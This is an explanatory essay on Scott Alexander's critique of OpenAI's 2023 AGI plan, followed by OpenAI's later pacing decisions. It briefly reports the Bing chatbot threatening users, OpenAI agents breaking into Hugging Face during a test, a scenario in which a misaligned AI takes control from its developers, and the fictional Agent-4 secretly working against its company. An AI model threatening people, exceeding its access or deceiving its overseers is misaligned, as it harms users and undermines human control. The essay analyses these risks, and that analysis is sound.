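# Scott Alexander's critique of OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and Beyond"

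## OpenAI's statement and Alexander's answer to it

*Planning for AGI and beyond* is an essay by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, about how the company intends to handle increasingly powerful AI systems. OpenAI published it on 24 February 2023, and the blogger Scott Alexander responded five days later on Astral Codex Ten with *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. Altman argued that society will cope better with powerful AI if it encounters weaker versions first, and he made several promises about what OpenAI would do as the danger grew. Alexander welcomed the promises, but he doubted that the argument for gradual release fitted a company moving as fast as OpenAI, and he did not know how far to believe the rest.

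Both texts use terms that some readers may not know. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", while Alexander glosses it as human-level AI, a slightly lower bar. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human, and OpenAI and Alexander both think it could follow AGI quite soon. Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what they should and to keep them under control. A timeline is the time left until AI becomes dangerous, or a forecast of that time. For example, someone who in 2023 expects superintelligence in 2043 gives alignment researchers twenty years. Much of Alexander's post is about who has been shortening that time and whether they had a good reason.

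### Two earlier criticisms

Altman and Elon Musk were the first co-chairs of OpenAI, which began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. They planned to make whatever it developed available to everyone, so that no single company would control the most powerful AI.

Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes under his first and middle names, objected within a week. He is one of the best-known writers of the rationalist community, a loose movement devoted to clear reasoning, many of whose members fear that advanced AI could kill everyone. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, grants that the plan makes sense if AI climbs slowly from below human level to above it and people can control it easily, because many roughly equal AIs will then keep one another in check. But AI might instead jump from the level of a cow to far beyond humans within weeks, or it might prove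 very hard to control. In those cases, Alexander argued, open publication lets the most careless developer set the pace. He pictured a race between Dr. Good, who tests his system for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who does not bother. Dr. Amoral is already faster, and if Dr. Good publishes his discoveries, Dr. Amoral can download them. The post became one of the standard texts on the subject. In *Clopen AI*, a survey of the debate on openness, Krakovna (2016) listed it beside a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

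Alexander wrote about OpenAI again in August 2022, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* It opens with an imaginary world in which oil companies and environmental activists belong to one happy "fossil fuel community" and go to the same parties. Alexander compared this to AI, where people worried about safety had helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies then pushing the technology forward. DeepMind could at least say it had hoped to avoid a race by gathering the talent in one place, he wrote, but OpenAI's creation "probably started a race" against DeepMind.

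Yet in the 2022 post Alexander opposed a campaign to shame the AI companies. He thought it would hurt only the companies capable of shame and pass the lead to others who cared less, and that alignment researchers would lose the money and the access to new models that the companies gave them. He called the case for turning on the companies "pretty slim". So although he thought OpenAI's founding had been a mistake, he had argued for staying on good terms with it less than seven months before the 2023 post.

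### The months around the statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made it famous, at the end of November 2022. In February 2023 its partner Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to the Bing search engine, and users soon reported that the chatbot had threatened them. Alexander expected OpenAI to announce GPT-4, its next large language model, "in a few months". OpenAI released it on 14 March, thirteen days after his post.

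The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 was also part of the background. Prosecutors charged its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, with fraud the next month. He had been a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and shares many members with the rationalists. Alexander's readers were already asking why they had trusted a likeable founder with good intentions, and near the end of his post he asks the same question about OpenAI.

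### What Altman wrote

Altman starts with the benefits he expects from AGI: abundance, a faster-growing economy, new scientific knowledge, and help for everyone with almost any mental task. He also names the risks of misuse, accidents and disruption to society. He writes that because the upside is so great, it is neither possible nor desirable for society to stop developing AGI forever. The word "forever" leaves room for a pause, and he returns to the idea of slowing down later in the statement.

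Altman then gives three principles. AGI should help humanity flourish. People should share its benefits, access to it, and its governance widely and fairly. And humanity has to get through "massive risks", which for Altman means releasing weaker systems and learning from them, so that people face fewer situations where they have only one chance to get things right.

Most of the statement concerns the short term, starting with gradual deployment. OpenAI wants to release successively stronger systems and gain experience with each in the real world. Altman argues that powerful AI will speed up change everywhere, and that people adjust to fast change more easily in small steps. A gradual transition gives the public and its institutions time to see what the systems do, adapt the economy and write regulation while the stakes are still fairly low. He adds that most expert predictions about AI have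 been wrong, so a plan made without real-world experience would probably be wrong too. He also thinks wider use of AI is good because it spreads power and brings more people into research.

Altman writes that OpenAI is becoming more cautious as its systems approach AGI. He says the company will act as if the risks were existential, meaning that they threaten humanity's survival, even though some people in the field think they are imaginary. If the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits, for instance because it was speeding up an unsafe race, OpenAI would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment, but Altman does not say how anyone would recognise that point.

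The second short-term task is to build models that are better aligned and easier to steer. Altman cites the step from the first GPT-3 to InstructGPT and ChatGPT as an early example. He wants society to agree on very wide limits for the use of AI and to leave individual users free within them. Products would start out cautious, but users could adjust them. OpenAI will need new alignment techniques as models outgrow the present ones. It plans to use AI to help people check the work of more complex models, and later to help invent better alignment techniques. Altman rejects a sharp line between safety work and capabilities work (making models more able) because, he says, OpenAI's best safety work has come from its most capable models. But he writes that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress has to increase.

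He covers the third task in one sentence, saying he hopes for a global conversation about how to govern AI systems, distribute what they earn and share access to them.

After this come the safeguards. Some already existed:

- OpenAI's Charter, a set of principles from 2018, contains what this report calls the stop-and-assist clause: late in the development of AGI, OpenAI would help another safety-conscious project that was ahead instead of racing it.
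- A cap limits what shareholders can earn, so that OpenAI has less reason to risk a catastrophe for profit.
- A nonprofit governs the company and can override its commercial side. It could even cancel what OpenAI owes its shareholders if safety required that.

The remaining safeguards are Altman's recommendations. He thinks developers like OpenAI should submit to independent audits before they release new systems, and he promises to say more about this later in 2023. At some point, outsiders may need to review a system before its developer begins to train it, and the most advanced developers may need to agree on a limit to how fast they increase their computing power. He wants public standards for when to stop a training run, when to release a model and when to withdraw one. He also thinks major governments should have insight into training runs above a certain size.

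The passage on the long term is the most alarming. Altman expects progress to continue past the first AGI, perhaps for a long time at the pace of the previous decade. A misaligned superintelligence, one that does not do what it should, could cause "grievous harm to the world", and so could a dictatorship that got far ahead with an obedient one. He worries especially about AGI that can speed up its own improvement. Even if that process began slowly, he expects its last stages to go quickly. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Altman thinks a slower takeoff is easier to make safe, and that developers will probably have to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures", if only to give society time to adapt. He and Alexander both think slowing down will be worth it at some point, but they disagree about whether that point has come.

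Altman put some of his more interesting claims in notes, which the thread *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* reprints on LessWrong, the rationalists' main discussion site. In one note he sorts possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether takeoff is slow or fast. He says many people at OpenAI think the safest combination is AGI soon with a slow takeoff. They expect short timelines to make coordination easier and to leave less of a compute overhang, meaning existing computing power that a better algorithm could suddenly exploit. In another note he admits that OpenAI was wrong at first to think it should release everything. Alexander had told the company something close to this in 2015, but Altman does not mention him, and Alexander does not discuss the admission in his reply.

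### How the draft changed

Altman thanks ten people for reviewing drafts, including Jack Clark of the rival company Anthropic, Brad Smith of Microsoft, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board. Another was Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence. MIRI (2023) published his notes, *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, on its blog on 14 March, the day GPT-4 was released. For each passage, they give Altman's draft, Soares's comment and the final wording, often with a blunter second comment.

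His notes show a few substantive changes. Altman wrote in the draft that he hoped to "avoid" a situation with only one chance to get it right, and changed this to "minimize" such situations in the final version. He also cut a sentence that referred to OpenAI's published approach to alignment. He added the line about safety progress growing relative to capability progress after Soares complained that capabilities were running far ahead of alignment, though one of the nine other reviewers may have asked for it. Soares was not satisfied. He thought Altman had reworded sentences to leave room for more views without changing his mind on the points that mattered, such as whether releasing weak systems does anything to smooth a sudden takeoff.

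### The order of Alexander's post

Alexander opens with an imaginary ExxonMobil statement on climate change to show why a fine-sounding promise about the future can leave its audience uneasy. He explains why people who fear AI blame OpenAI for "burning" timeline, his phrase for shortening it by speeding up AI progress. He then compares Altman's argument for gradual deployment with OpenAI's release schedule and finds that it does not explain the company's speed. He reconstructs three longer arguments that OpenAI might have in mind, about keeping a lead over rivals, computing power, and a frightening but limited accident that would make the world take notice. He admits that he is guessing and has not asked OpenAI. After giving his doubts about these arguments, he considers a more cynical reading, that OpenAI is a normal corporation trying to defuse criticism, and recalls FTX. He ends on a friendlier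 note, thanking OpenAI, discussing the Charter clause and the passage on audits, asking for firmer commitments, and setting himself a reminder to check on them a year later.

Alexander argues with selected passages of OpenAI's statement. He quotes it at length three times, on gradual deployment, on OpenAI's structure and on audits, and he also quotes the Charter. He does not address the parts about steerable models and the global conversation, the long-term passage or the notes. One reader complained in the Astral Codex Ten comments that Alexander had presented the argument about computing power as his own reconstruction, although the note on short timelines and slow takeoff already contained it. The complaint is fair, but the note is very brief and Alexander spells out the steps. Soares provides a line-by-line commentary on the statement.

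### Where people discussed it

The largest discussion of the post was in its own comment section, which runs to more than 150,000 characters. Much of it is about AI risk in general. A robotics researcher wrote that we would probably not see AGI in our lifetimes, because deep learning needs far more data than a person does. Several readers thought China would press ahead whatever Western companies did. Others disputed Alexander's remark that chatbots had tried to blackmail and threaten people, arguing that users had coaxed such text out of them.

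On 11 March, a user called Akash posted excerpts from Alexander's critique on LessWrong under the title *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* (Akash, 2023). The post also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The LessWrong thread drew little discussion. The Forum copy did better, with a score of 105, but it received only four comments, all siding with Alexander. One commenter, a former climate activist who had organised a protest outside Exxon's offices, vouched from experience for Alexander's comparison of OpenAI to Exxon.

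The real exchange of views on LessWrong is in the thread on *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, which is about the statement itself. Some commenters praised Altman for setting out his views clearly and for naming the risk of extinction. Others suspected that he had decided to go fast and then found reasons for it. They argued at length over how likely a fast takeoff is and disagreed about what he meant by a compute overhang.

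## Does gradual deployment justify OpenAI's pace?

### The ExxonMobil comparison

Alexander imagines a statement in which ExxonMobil calls preventing climate change its core value, says it has listened to the leading activists, and promises to do everything they want once climate change starts to be a real threat. An environmentalist reading this would feel flattered and then uneasy. They would wonder whether there is one moment when climate change becomes a threat, whether anyone would notice it, whether it is still in the future, and whether the company plans to carry on as usual until then. Even an honest oil company would be tempted to keep waiting for final proof, since it can go on pumping oil in the meantime. Alexander felt the same way about OpenAI. He read OpenAI's statement as showing that the company was neither sorry for what it had done nor planning to stop, yet expected to do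 everything right at some later point of its own choosing.

Alexander himself raised the obvious objection that oil does harm all the time, whereas AI may be harmless until it crosses some threshold. Half a degree of warming is bad and a full degree is worse, but GPT-3 hurt nobody, and he thought GPT-4 probably wouldn't either. He found the promise more believable from OpenAI than he would from ExxonMobil.

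A reader in the Astral Codex Ten comments went further and called the ExxonMobil analogy bad. The reader argued that if business as usual is dangerous only in the future, it makes sense to change course only in the future, and that OpenAI will likely recognise the danger when it comes. That last step is doubtful. Another commenter disliked the comparison because scientists can measure global warming and model its causes, while nobody can do either for AGI. This is true, but it makes OpenAI's promise harder to rely on, because OpenAI has no comparable way to measure the danger.

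### Burning timeline or discovering it

Alexander answers the objection by arguing that even harmless chatbots shorten the time left to prepare for superintelligence. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that in 2022, forecasters on Metaculus expected human-like AI in 2040 and superintelligence around 2043. By early 2023, OpenAI had invested heavily in AI and advanced the state of the art, and the forecast for superintelligence had moved to 2031. That left alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty. He compared them to environmentalists who expect to have solar power ready by 2045, then learn that ExxonMobil has invented a super-oil that will put every major city under water by 2031.

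The subtraction is right, but it measures OpenAI's effect only if OpenAI caused the whole shift. Alexander also doubted the new forecast, writing in brackets that it seemed "kind of like an over-update". If a reasonable forecast in 2023 would have been 2035, the researchers had lost eight years and had twelve left. One reader told him that if he thought Metaculus was wrong, he should enter his own forecast there and collect the free points.

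The best reply to the argument came from a commenter who imagined a diamond mine with a portal to hell somewhere below it. Miners keep digging a few feet deeper because they want diamonds and hell is probably not that close. One day a miner breaks through into a cavern a thousand feet deep, and forecasts of a demon invasion jump. The priests condemn him for bringing everyone a thousand feet closer to hell, but he removed only ten feet of dirt. The cavern was already there, and finding it with radar would have raised the forecasts just as much. The commenter thought the GPT releases had similarly shown that AGI was easier to build than people had believed. By contrast, a president who announced a trillion-dollar AGI programme would be more like a man bringing a thousand pounds of TNT to the mine.

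A release can reveal how much time was left all along, or it can bring superintelligence closer, and the Metaculus figures mix the two effects. To measure the acceleration, we would have to compare the 2031 forecast with one by someone who knew everything the GPT models had shown but imagined a future without OpenAI. If that person's forecast were 2032, eleven of Alexander's twelve years would reflect new information, and OpenAI's acceleration would account for one. This would fit with the view of one commenter, who doubted that OpenAI had sped anything up by more than twelve months. Researchers would then have lost one year out of nine, which is still a loss but a much smaller one. The new information may even have helped them, because planning for 2043 would be a mistake if superintelligence comes in 2031.

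The story omits that a miner who shows everyone a cavern full of diamonds will attract more miners. News that AGI is easier than expected also reaches investors and rival companies, who can act on it faster than alignment researchers can. One commenter said the release of ChatGPT and the Bing chatbot had made everyone see "bigger dollar signs", and considered Microsoft's taunting of Google the biggest escalation in recent history. Another quoted a report that Elon Musk was recruiting researchers to build a rival to ChatGPT. He reportedly objected to ChatGPT's safeguards against offensive text, so OpenAI's product had helped provoke a competitor with fewer restrictions.

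The most useful evidence for telling the two effects apart would be whether Google and Facebook were already developing comparable models before they saw OpenAI's, and whether their budgets and hiring rose above the earlier trend afterwards. Alexander reports that several companies had comparable language models within months, but this fits either account, since they might have been nearly there anyway or followed OpenAI's example. Spending on chips matters too. One commenter argued that chip makers such as Nvidia set the long-run pace, and that a developer cannot keep spending ten times as much on each new generation of models for long. That would limit how much OpenAI could speed up progress by itself, but not how much it could do so by attracting other people's investment in chips. The timing of changes in forecasts might also help, because a jump on the day of a demonstration mostly reflects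 news about existing progress, while a jump after a rival announces a crash programme reflects a real change of speed.

Alexander offers little of this evidence. It seems very likely that OpenAI shortened the time left before AGI, but neither his figures nor later events show by how much. Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, so a forecast of 2031 no longer looks like much of an overreaction. But AGI could arrive early whether OpenAI sped up progress or only revealed that AGI was already close.

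Calendar years are also only a rough measure of how much research can get done. If alarm about chatbots multiplied the number of alignment researchers by two and a half, they could put in as many hours in eight years as the original number would have in twenty. But some research has to be done in sequence, and adding people does not speed that up.

### Release, wait, learn

OpenAI's answer to the worry about timelines is that having real AI systems helps people prepare. Altman's argument for gradual deployment goes roughly like this:

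1. Powerful AI will make the world change faster, and people and institutions cope better with several small changes than with one large one.
2. Most predictions about AI have been wrong, so people need experience with real systems to learn how to handle them.
3. Early systems are fairly weak, so mistakes with them are cheap.
4. What people learn from weak systems will mostly hold for stronger ones.
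5. Therefore, developers should release successively stronger systems as they go, instead of building one very powerful system in secret and releasing it at the end.

Altman does not state the fourth premise, but his argument depends on it. If it is false, people could learn a great deal from ChatGPT and still be unprepared for AGI.

Alexander mostly doesn't dispute the premises, but he objects that the conclusion doesn't support what OpenAI was doing. Someone who took the argument seriously would release one AI, then wait to release the next until society had fully adapted and alignment researchers had learned everything they could from the first. Instead, GPT-4 was due soon after ChatGPT and the Bing chatbot, and nobody thought society had even partly adapted to those. Alexander grants that OpenAI was gradual in the sense that it wasn't hoarding years of secret research to release all at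 once, but he thinks there were many better plans than either hoarding research or going at full speed.

How fast a company's models improve is a separate question from how often it releases them. Suppose a company's best model becomes twice as capable every year. If it releases a model every three months, the public gets smaller steps than with one release a year, and Altman's argument supports the smaller steps. But by the end of the year, the public has an equally capable model either way. The argument gives no reason why capability should double every year rather than every three years. If people adjust better to slow change, three years sounds preferable.

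This also shows that Alexander's plan to pause releases works only if OpenAI slows its research too. If the company had stopped releasing models for two years while continuing research at full speed, the next release would have been a much bigger jump. Alexander clearly has research in mind, since he complains about research at full speed, but his list of steps mentions only releases.

Alexander's standard is also too strict as he states it. A commenter pointed out that society has not fully adapted to sugar, processed food, social media or cars, and asked why full adaptation had suddenly become the test of responsible progress. It is also too strict to require learning everything about one system before releasing the next. An AI safety researcher in the comments noted that people still did not understand the insides of AlexNet, an image recogniser from 2012, or AlphaZero, a game-playing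 system from 2017, so under this rule AlexNet's successor might still be unreleased.

A weaker rule would be that people's ability to handle AI should not keep falling further behind what AI can do. OpenAI could meet this rule without waiting for everyone to finish adapting to ChatGPT. It would need to show that the list of known but unsolved problems was getting shorter, or at least not growing with each release. Altman had already accepted something similar when he wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress has to increase.

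There was a decent case that OpenAI was failing this test too. The alignment researchers Alexander had spoken to said they had enough work with existing systems and would prefer to understand those before the next generation arrived. One of them thought the case for speeding up had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did. Bing's threats to users also suggested that companies could release a new product before applying what they knew from the last one. But this evidence comes from only a few unnamed researchers and one bad launch. The launch also taught people something, and one commenter thought OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft had probably done more for public support of AI safety than anything anyone else had done.

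### The one-shot problem and the speed of takeoff

Nate Soares made a different objection in his comments on the draft. He did not think that deploying weak systems would help much with situations where humanity has only one chance to get things right. The usual reason for this view is that, at some point, an AI system may be able to take control from its developers for the first time. If it is misaligned, they will not get to fix it and try again. Earlier systems could not take control, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of what an AI will do once it can.

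Soares suspected that the talk of learning from deployment was a rationalisation for carrying on with the fun work of making AI more capable. He pointed out that developers could also learn from the systems they already had by studying how they work inside. He thought that if capabilities had stopped advancing then, alignment researchers would still have needed many years to catch up. Like Alexander, Soares wanted more time, but he would not have been satisfied with Alexander's plan. Someone could wait after every release, learn a lot about chatbots, and still not know how to align the first really dangerous system.

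This problem is much more serious if takeoff is fast. A takeoff lasting many years would give people a long series of fairly dangerous systems to learn from, but if it takes weeks, the last system they studied may be nothing like the one they have to control. The note in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* shows that many people at OpenAI hoped moving quickly would make a slow takeoff more likely. That hope depends on the argument about computing power, which the next section covers.

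On LessWrong, a commenter complained that Altman was not taking a fast takeoff seriously. The commenter also thought he was not facing the possibility that alignment is more than an engineering problem that people can solve fairly easily once they have earlier systems to practise on. Another user, DragonGod, replied that there was nothing wrong with ignoring a fast takeoff of the kind MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky described, in which an AI rewrites itself and becomes vastly more capable in a very short time. DragonGod knew the arguments well and found them grossly implausible. A third user put the chance of a fast takeoff at 1 to 5 percent, partly because ordinary computers face physical limits that the brain is already close to, and thought most effort should go into the likelier scenarios.

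DragonGod's defence has a gap, whoever was right about takeoff. The first commenter complained that Altman had not answered the arguments and that people who run AI companies have an incentive to believe the more comfortable view. The commenter had never claimed that everyone who understood the arguments must accept them.

Even a 5 percent chance of a fast takeoff would call for a plan, because Altman was setting policy for a company whose mistakes could affect everyone, and he had promised to act as if the risks were existential. Concentrating on the most likely scenario is advice better suited to a researcher choosing a project.

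### The 2025 version

OpenAI restated its position in 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which contrasts two pictures of AI progress. In the discontinuous picture, AI jumps from solving toy problems to changing the world, and all anyone can do beforehand is practise for that moment. In the continuous picture, the first AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers make each system safe by learning from the one before. OpenAI says it used to hold the first view and now holds the second, in which deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". It adds that people's reactions to ChatGPT depended on which picture they already held.

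Altman had already written in 2023 that the first AGI would be a point on a continuum, so the change is smaller than it sounds. But OpenAI now openly rests its case on the assumption the LessWrong commenters had been debating. That assumption may not be enough, because danger can rise suddenly even when usefulness rises smoothly. A model that gets slightly better at hacking every month may one month become good enough to break out of its test environment. OpenAI partly concedes this when it warns that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones.

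The 2025 text doesn't settle the question of pace either. If developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, they need enough time to learn from it. OpenAI does say that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might test the model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. This is more specific than Altman's 2023 promise to change his plans if the balance shifted.

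OpenAI's example of the old approach was GPT-2, a 2019 language model. OpenAI at first released only a smaller version because it feared misuse, a decision it described in 2025 as "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagreed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argued that GPT-2's gradual release was already iterative deployment, and that many safety experts had appreciated the care OpenAI took given what people knew then.

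Brundage has the stronger argument. OpenAI released a small model, watched what happened and then released a larger one, which is about as close as it has come to what Alexander recommends. It is also unfair to judge the caution by the fact that GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, since nobody could be sure of that in advance. OpenAI seems to have adjusted its account slightly. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a version in which OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2, while the current page says it "initially didn't release" it. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but said it had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. About a year earlier, OpenAI had presented GPT-2 as an example of the opposite approach.

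### Slowing down in 2026

Altman comes close to Alexander's view in *Our principles* (April 2026), where he says that society needs to contend with each new level of AI capability, understand it and integrate it, and that this "requires time". He also expects periods when OpenAI and others will have to solve serious safety problems before going further. He does not say how much time society needs, or whether it was getting enough.

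In June Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown of frontier AI when necessary. The same document lists building an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals. Altman and Pachocki argue that alignment research needs an automated researcher's help to make fast progress. But they also expect that AI research done by AI will determine the pace of progress within a few years, so if they succeed, society will have less time to adjust to each new level of capability.

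That month OpenAI also decided to give its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners before the public. The Trump administration had asked for this, according to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026), so it may not show that OpenAI chose gradual deployment out of caution.

The best evidence for learning from use came in July. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company had let some of its staff use a model trained to work on long tasks, and saw new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. This supports Altman's premise that planning in the abstract is not enough. But OpenAI found the failures through only limited internal use, so the episode is a weaker argument for releasing models to the public.

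OpenAI slowed its model development in August 2026. On 7 August, it told Axios that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had "critical" cyber capabilities. Its Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities, required it to slow work on the model until the right safeguards were in place (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company's agents had also recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

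This is the kind of waiting Alexander's recipe needs, because it applied to training as well as to releases. It also shows that gradual deployment doesn't prevent harm that a model does before its release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, and OpenAI now says that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models become more capable.

However, the wait was mainly to put safeguards in place, and much less to give society time to adapt. On 1 September, twenty-five days after the first warning, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the critical level and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it. That may be enough time to secure a research cluster, but it is far too little for governments to write regulation, one of the things Altman had said a gradual transition would allow.

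OpenAI's statements became more cautious that autumn. In a September essay, *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's Chief Scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and worried that nobody was prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly. He said OpenAI would hold off on further scaling by itself if necessary, but that broader measures were needed. At the end of the month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want safeguards in place before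 each step up. Altman and Brockman still think it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they now accept that developers should have to meet conditions before taking the next step, which is most of what Alexander had asked for in 2023.

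## Three arguments for going fast now

Alexander doubted that gradual deployment was OpenAI's whole reason for moving so fast. On Astral Codex Ten, he reconstructed three longer arguments from debates he had heard, which he called the race, compute and fire alarm arguments. In each, alignment researchers lose some time now, while AI is fairly harmless, and gain some later, when it is about to become dangerous.

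### The arguments step by step

The race argument is for developers who are ahead of their rivals:

1. Alignment researchers learn more from AI systems that are closer to the dangerous ones. Studying factory robots in the 1970s would have taught them nothing useful. In 2023 they could study how to stop a chatbot from saying bad words, but not how to stop an AGI from inventing superweapons.
2. So a year of research just before dangerous AI arrives is worth more than a year of research now.
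3. The careful developers have a lead over the careless ones, say of two years.
4. They can spend this lead on going slower, but only once. After that, the others will have caught up and will set the pace.
5. Therefore, the careful developers should go at full speed now and slow down just before AI becomes dangerous.

Alexander notes that people who make this argument usually consider themselves the careful ones, and that the others are usually some combination of Mark Zuckerberg and China.

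The compute argument is about making takeoff slower:

1. People can probably cope with an AI a little smarter than they are (Alexander says IQ 200), but maybe not with one that is far smarter (IQ 1000).
2. An AI at the lower level is the best kind to study. It is dangerous enough to teach researchers something, and probably still cooperative enough to help them. So there should be as much time as possible between the two levels.
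3. AI improves through better algorithms and through more computing power. Computing power grows slowly and visibly. A company that has just spent $100 million on computers needs a while to find $1 billion, and people would notice a rogue AI ordering a billion dollars' worth of chips.
4. If researchers find the easy algorithmic improvements now, an AI at the lower level will need much more computing power to get much smarter. If they don't, it could find those improvements itself and reach the higher level before anyone notices.
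5. Therefore, researchers should do a lot of AI research now.

The fire alarm argument is about how people will react to an accident:

1. At some point an AI will do something frightening but limited, such as killing a few people with a drone.
2. Everyone will then agree that AI is dangerous. More of the world's best scientists may go into alignment, and the companies may agree to stop racing.
3. This response will take time. Five years before the arrival of misaligned superintelligence might be early enough for the accident, but five months might not.
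4. Going faster now may lengthen the interval between the accident and the real danger.
5. Therefore, developers should go faster now.

The fourth step of the fire alarm argument relies on Alexander's race and compute arguments to show that going fast would put more time between a frightening accident and the real danger. Without that extra time, going fast wouldn't help, because there would presumably still be such an accident at some point if AI progressed slowly.

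### When the trade pays

Alexander thinks that burning timeline now is a good deal only under three conditions. It has to actually buy time later, a little time later has to be worth a lot of time now, and everyone has to play their part without ruining the plan at the last second. These conditions fit into a simple inequality. Going fast pays if

p × v × G > L

where L is the number of years lost now, G is the number of years gained later if the plan works, v is how many times more valuable a later year is than a present one, and p is the chance that the plan holds.

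To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer with a two-year lead goes fast now and plans to use the lead to slow down later. Researchers lose two years now and expect to gain two later. If later years are three times as valuable and the plan has a 50 percent chance of holding, the expected gain is worth 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 3 present years. That is more than the two lost, so going fast is the better choice. But if rivals have closed the gap to three months by the time AI becomes dangerous, the expected gain is only 0.5 × 3 × 0.25, or about 0.4. Even if the plan were certain to hold, a later year would then have to be worth more than eight present ones for going fast to be better.

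The inequality understates the possible harm of going fast, because it counts a failed plan only as wasted time. The result is worse if the plan fails because a careless company has used the extra progress to build something dangerous.

Alexander is sceptical of all three conditions. As evidence against later time being more valuable, he cites alignment researchers who told him they already had their hands full. One of his readers added that research builds on earlier research, so someone who waited for strong AI before starting would be like a researcher who had missed everything since factory robots and had to catch up in a hurry. The value of a later year therefore partly depends on how well researchers have used the earlier ones. Still, I think it's hard to deny that later time is worth more. Researchers could not have used ChatGPT to study the failures that OpenAI found in its long-horizon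 model in 2026.

### Can anyone keep a lead?

Alexander's main evidence against the race argument is how quickly rivals caught up. He says DeepMind thought it was establishing a lead in 2008, until OpenAI caught up. DeepMind wasn't founded until 2010, but the error doesn't affect his argument. More importantly, Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to GPT within a few months, and small start-ups soon matched OpenAI's image generator DALL-E with Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. He concludes that OpenAI's research advanced the whole field without giving OpenAI a commanding lead.

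Release dates are an imperfect measure of a lead because companies have stronger models that they haven't released, as OpenAI clearly did with GPT-4 when Alexander wrote. But a few unreleased models would not turn a lead of months into one of two years. Some of his readers doubted that OpenAI had ever led, and one thought DeepMind was still five to ten years ahead. If nobody can tell who is leading or by how much, a developer can't know how long it can slow down without being overtaken.

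The best reply to Alexander is that OpenAI's rivals would have advanced anyway. One reader pointed out that OpenAI had not published its models for Facebook or anyone else to copy, so if it had paused, the others would have carried on and the race would have lost a developer that at least worried about safety. This is a good reason to think OpenAI sped up AI progress less than Alexander feared. But it doesn't fix the race argument, because a company whose rivals are a few months behind has very little time to slow down later before they catch up. The reply supports a more modest plan, in which a careful company stays near the front to influence the others. That plan works only if the company really is more careful than they are.

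The leading AI developers were still close together in late 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the strongest public models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were Chinese and some months behind. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), American companies and policymakers feared that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China.

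By then, OpenAI's own chief scientist thought the time to slow down was near. Pachocki wrote on 6 September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". In the race argument, this is when the leader uses its lead to slow down. OpenAI had paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in, but it released GPT-6 Astra three days before Pachocki's essay, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) recounts. More than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had already signed a letter acknowledging that no company was in a position to slow down by itself, so people at the leading companies did not believe that any of them had a lead it could safely give up.

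### A laboratory decides in "AI 2027"

Alexander later helped former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about this decision. According to the credits that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alexander volunteered to rewrite the team's material in an engaging style.

The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In September 2027, its researchers find signs that their newest AI, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. The safety team wants to stop using it and have an older, weaker AI design a more transparent successor. But the evidence is circumstantial, and the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind. In one of the two endings, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

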